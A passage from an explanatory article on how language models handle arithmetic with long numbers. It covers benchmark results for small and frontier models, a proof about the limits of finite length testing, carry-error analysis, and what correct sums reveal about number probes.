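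Sadeghi and colleagues ran GSM-Ranges on Qwen3.5-0.8B, an open model with 752 million parameters by their count. They then trained the model further on arithmetic and word problems, with added layers that calculate using their number vectors. They tested this version both with the added layers on and with them off.

| Version | Level 1 | Level 3 | Level 5 | Level 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As released | 59.5% | 43.0% | 29.5% | 28.0% |
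| Trained further, layers on | 55.0% | 46.5% | 43.0% | 43.0% |
| Trained further, layers off | 55.5% | 46.0% | 42.5% | 40.5% |

The released model lost about 32 points between the first and last levels, while the retrained one lost 12. Most of the improvement at level 6 remained when the added layers were turned off, so it came from the extra training. The layers helped more with longer numbers. On simple word problems with 14 to 20 digits, the released model scored 1.3%, and the retrained model scored 39.7% with the layers and 12.0% without them.

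### Current systems and very long numbers

These small models are far less capable than current systems. In October 2026, *Sketchpad* (Mohsenvand, 2026) tested several models on 220 problems, including sums of up to 1,000 digits and products of up to 20 digits. The three strongest models it tested from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google could write out long reasoning before answering. The table shows how many of the 20 problems of each type each model solved. Qwen's results are for direct answers, where it did better.

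| Model | Sums, 100 digits | Sums, 300 digits | Sums, 1,000 digits | Products, 20 digits | All 220 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 20 | 18 | 19 | 20 | 217 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 20 | 19 | 17 | 20 | 216 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 20 | 18 | 9 | 20 | 207 |
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 23 |

Even Qwen's limit depends on how it works through a problem. Mohsenvand trained an add-on for Qwen that performs one step of written arithmetic at a time. At each step the model sees only three cells of a worksheet, and an ordinary program moves from cell to cell. This version solved all 220 problems. The model also handled all 2,446 possible views of the cells correctly. If the program is also correct, this guarantees the right answer for numbers of any length.

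Mohsenvand proves that no finite set of tests can give such a guarantee if each step can also read the earlier steps, as it can when a model writes out its reasoning. The proof adds a small error signal to a model that is otherwise correct. After n tokens, k of which are inputs to be processed, the signal has strength

4Rk / (3M + 5 + n),

where R is the lead of the correct output over the wrong one and M is the length of the longest test. Up to length M, the signal is always weaker than R, so the model passes every test. In longer contexts it approaches 4R · k/n, which is enough to change the output if inputs make up more than a quarter of the tokens. Testing a model up to some length therefore leaves its behaviour on longer problems open.

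Accuracy can also decline with length when the model handles each digit as well as before. In *AI-rithmetic*, Bie, Dick and colleagues (2026) asked an earlier generation of models for sums of up to 100 digits and told them to write only the answer. Most errors came from misaligned digits or from columns where the digits sum to 9 or 10, so the carry is easy to misjudge. These two types made up 92.4% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's errors and 62.9% of GPT-5's. About a fifth of all columns have digits that sum to 9 or 10. If a model gets each of these columns wrong independently with probability p, it gets all n of them right with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. If p stays at 1%, that probability is about 96% for 20-digit numbers, 82% for 100 digits and 13% for 1,000 digits.

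### What a correct answer shows

Some tasks are better tests than others of whether a model can use a whole number. A model could pick the larger of two random seven-digit numbers 94% of the time by comparing only their first digits, which differ in eight of nine pairs, and guessing when they match. Addition is a stricter test because the exact sum depends on every digit of both numbers. If a model reliably adds new pairs of seven-digit numbers, it must have access to all their digits.

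The model doesn't need all of a number's digits in one place, whereas most number probes read a single vector. Attention lets the model look back at each digit token when it needs it, and written reasoning lets it store intermediate results as text. *Efficient Numeracy in Language Models through Single-token Number Encodings* (Kreitner, Hager and colleagues, 2025) found that leading models of the time could compare and sort numbers almost perfectly, but needed long reasoning, often 5,000 to 30,000 tokens for a single calculation, to multiply or divide them well. A correct product obtained this way doesn't show that any one hidden state contained the value of either number.

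A closer comparison with a probe would give the model the same numbers and have it answer directly, without written reasoning or a calculator. If the model then adds seven-digit numbers correctly but a probe trained on 0 to 999 misreads them, the model's hidden states must carry usable information about the larger numbers. The probe would be failing because it has the wrong weights, reads only one token, or can't decode the form in which the model stores the value.
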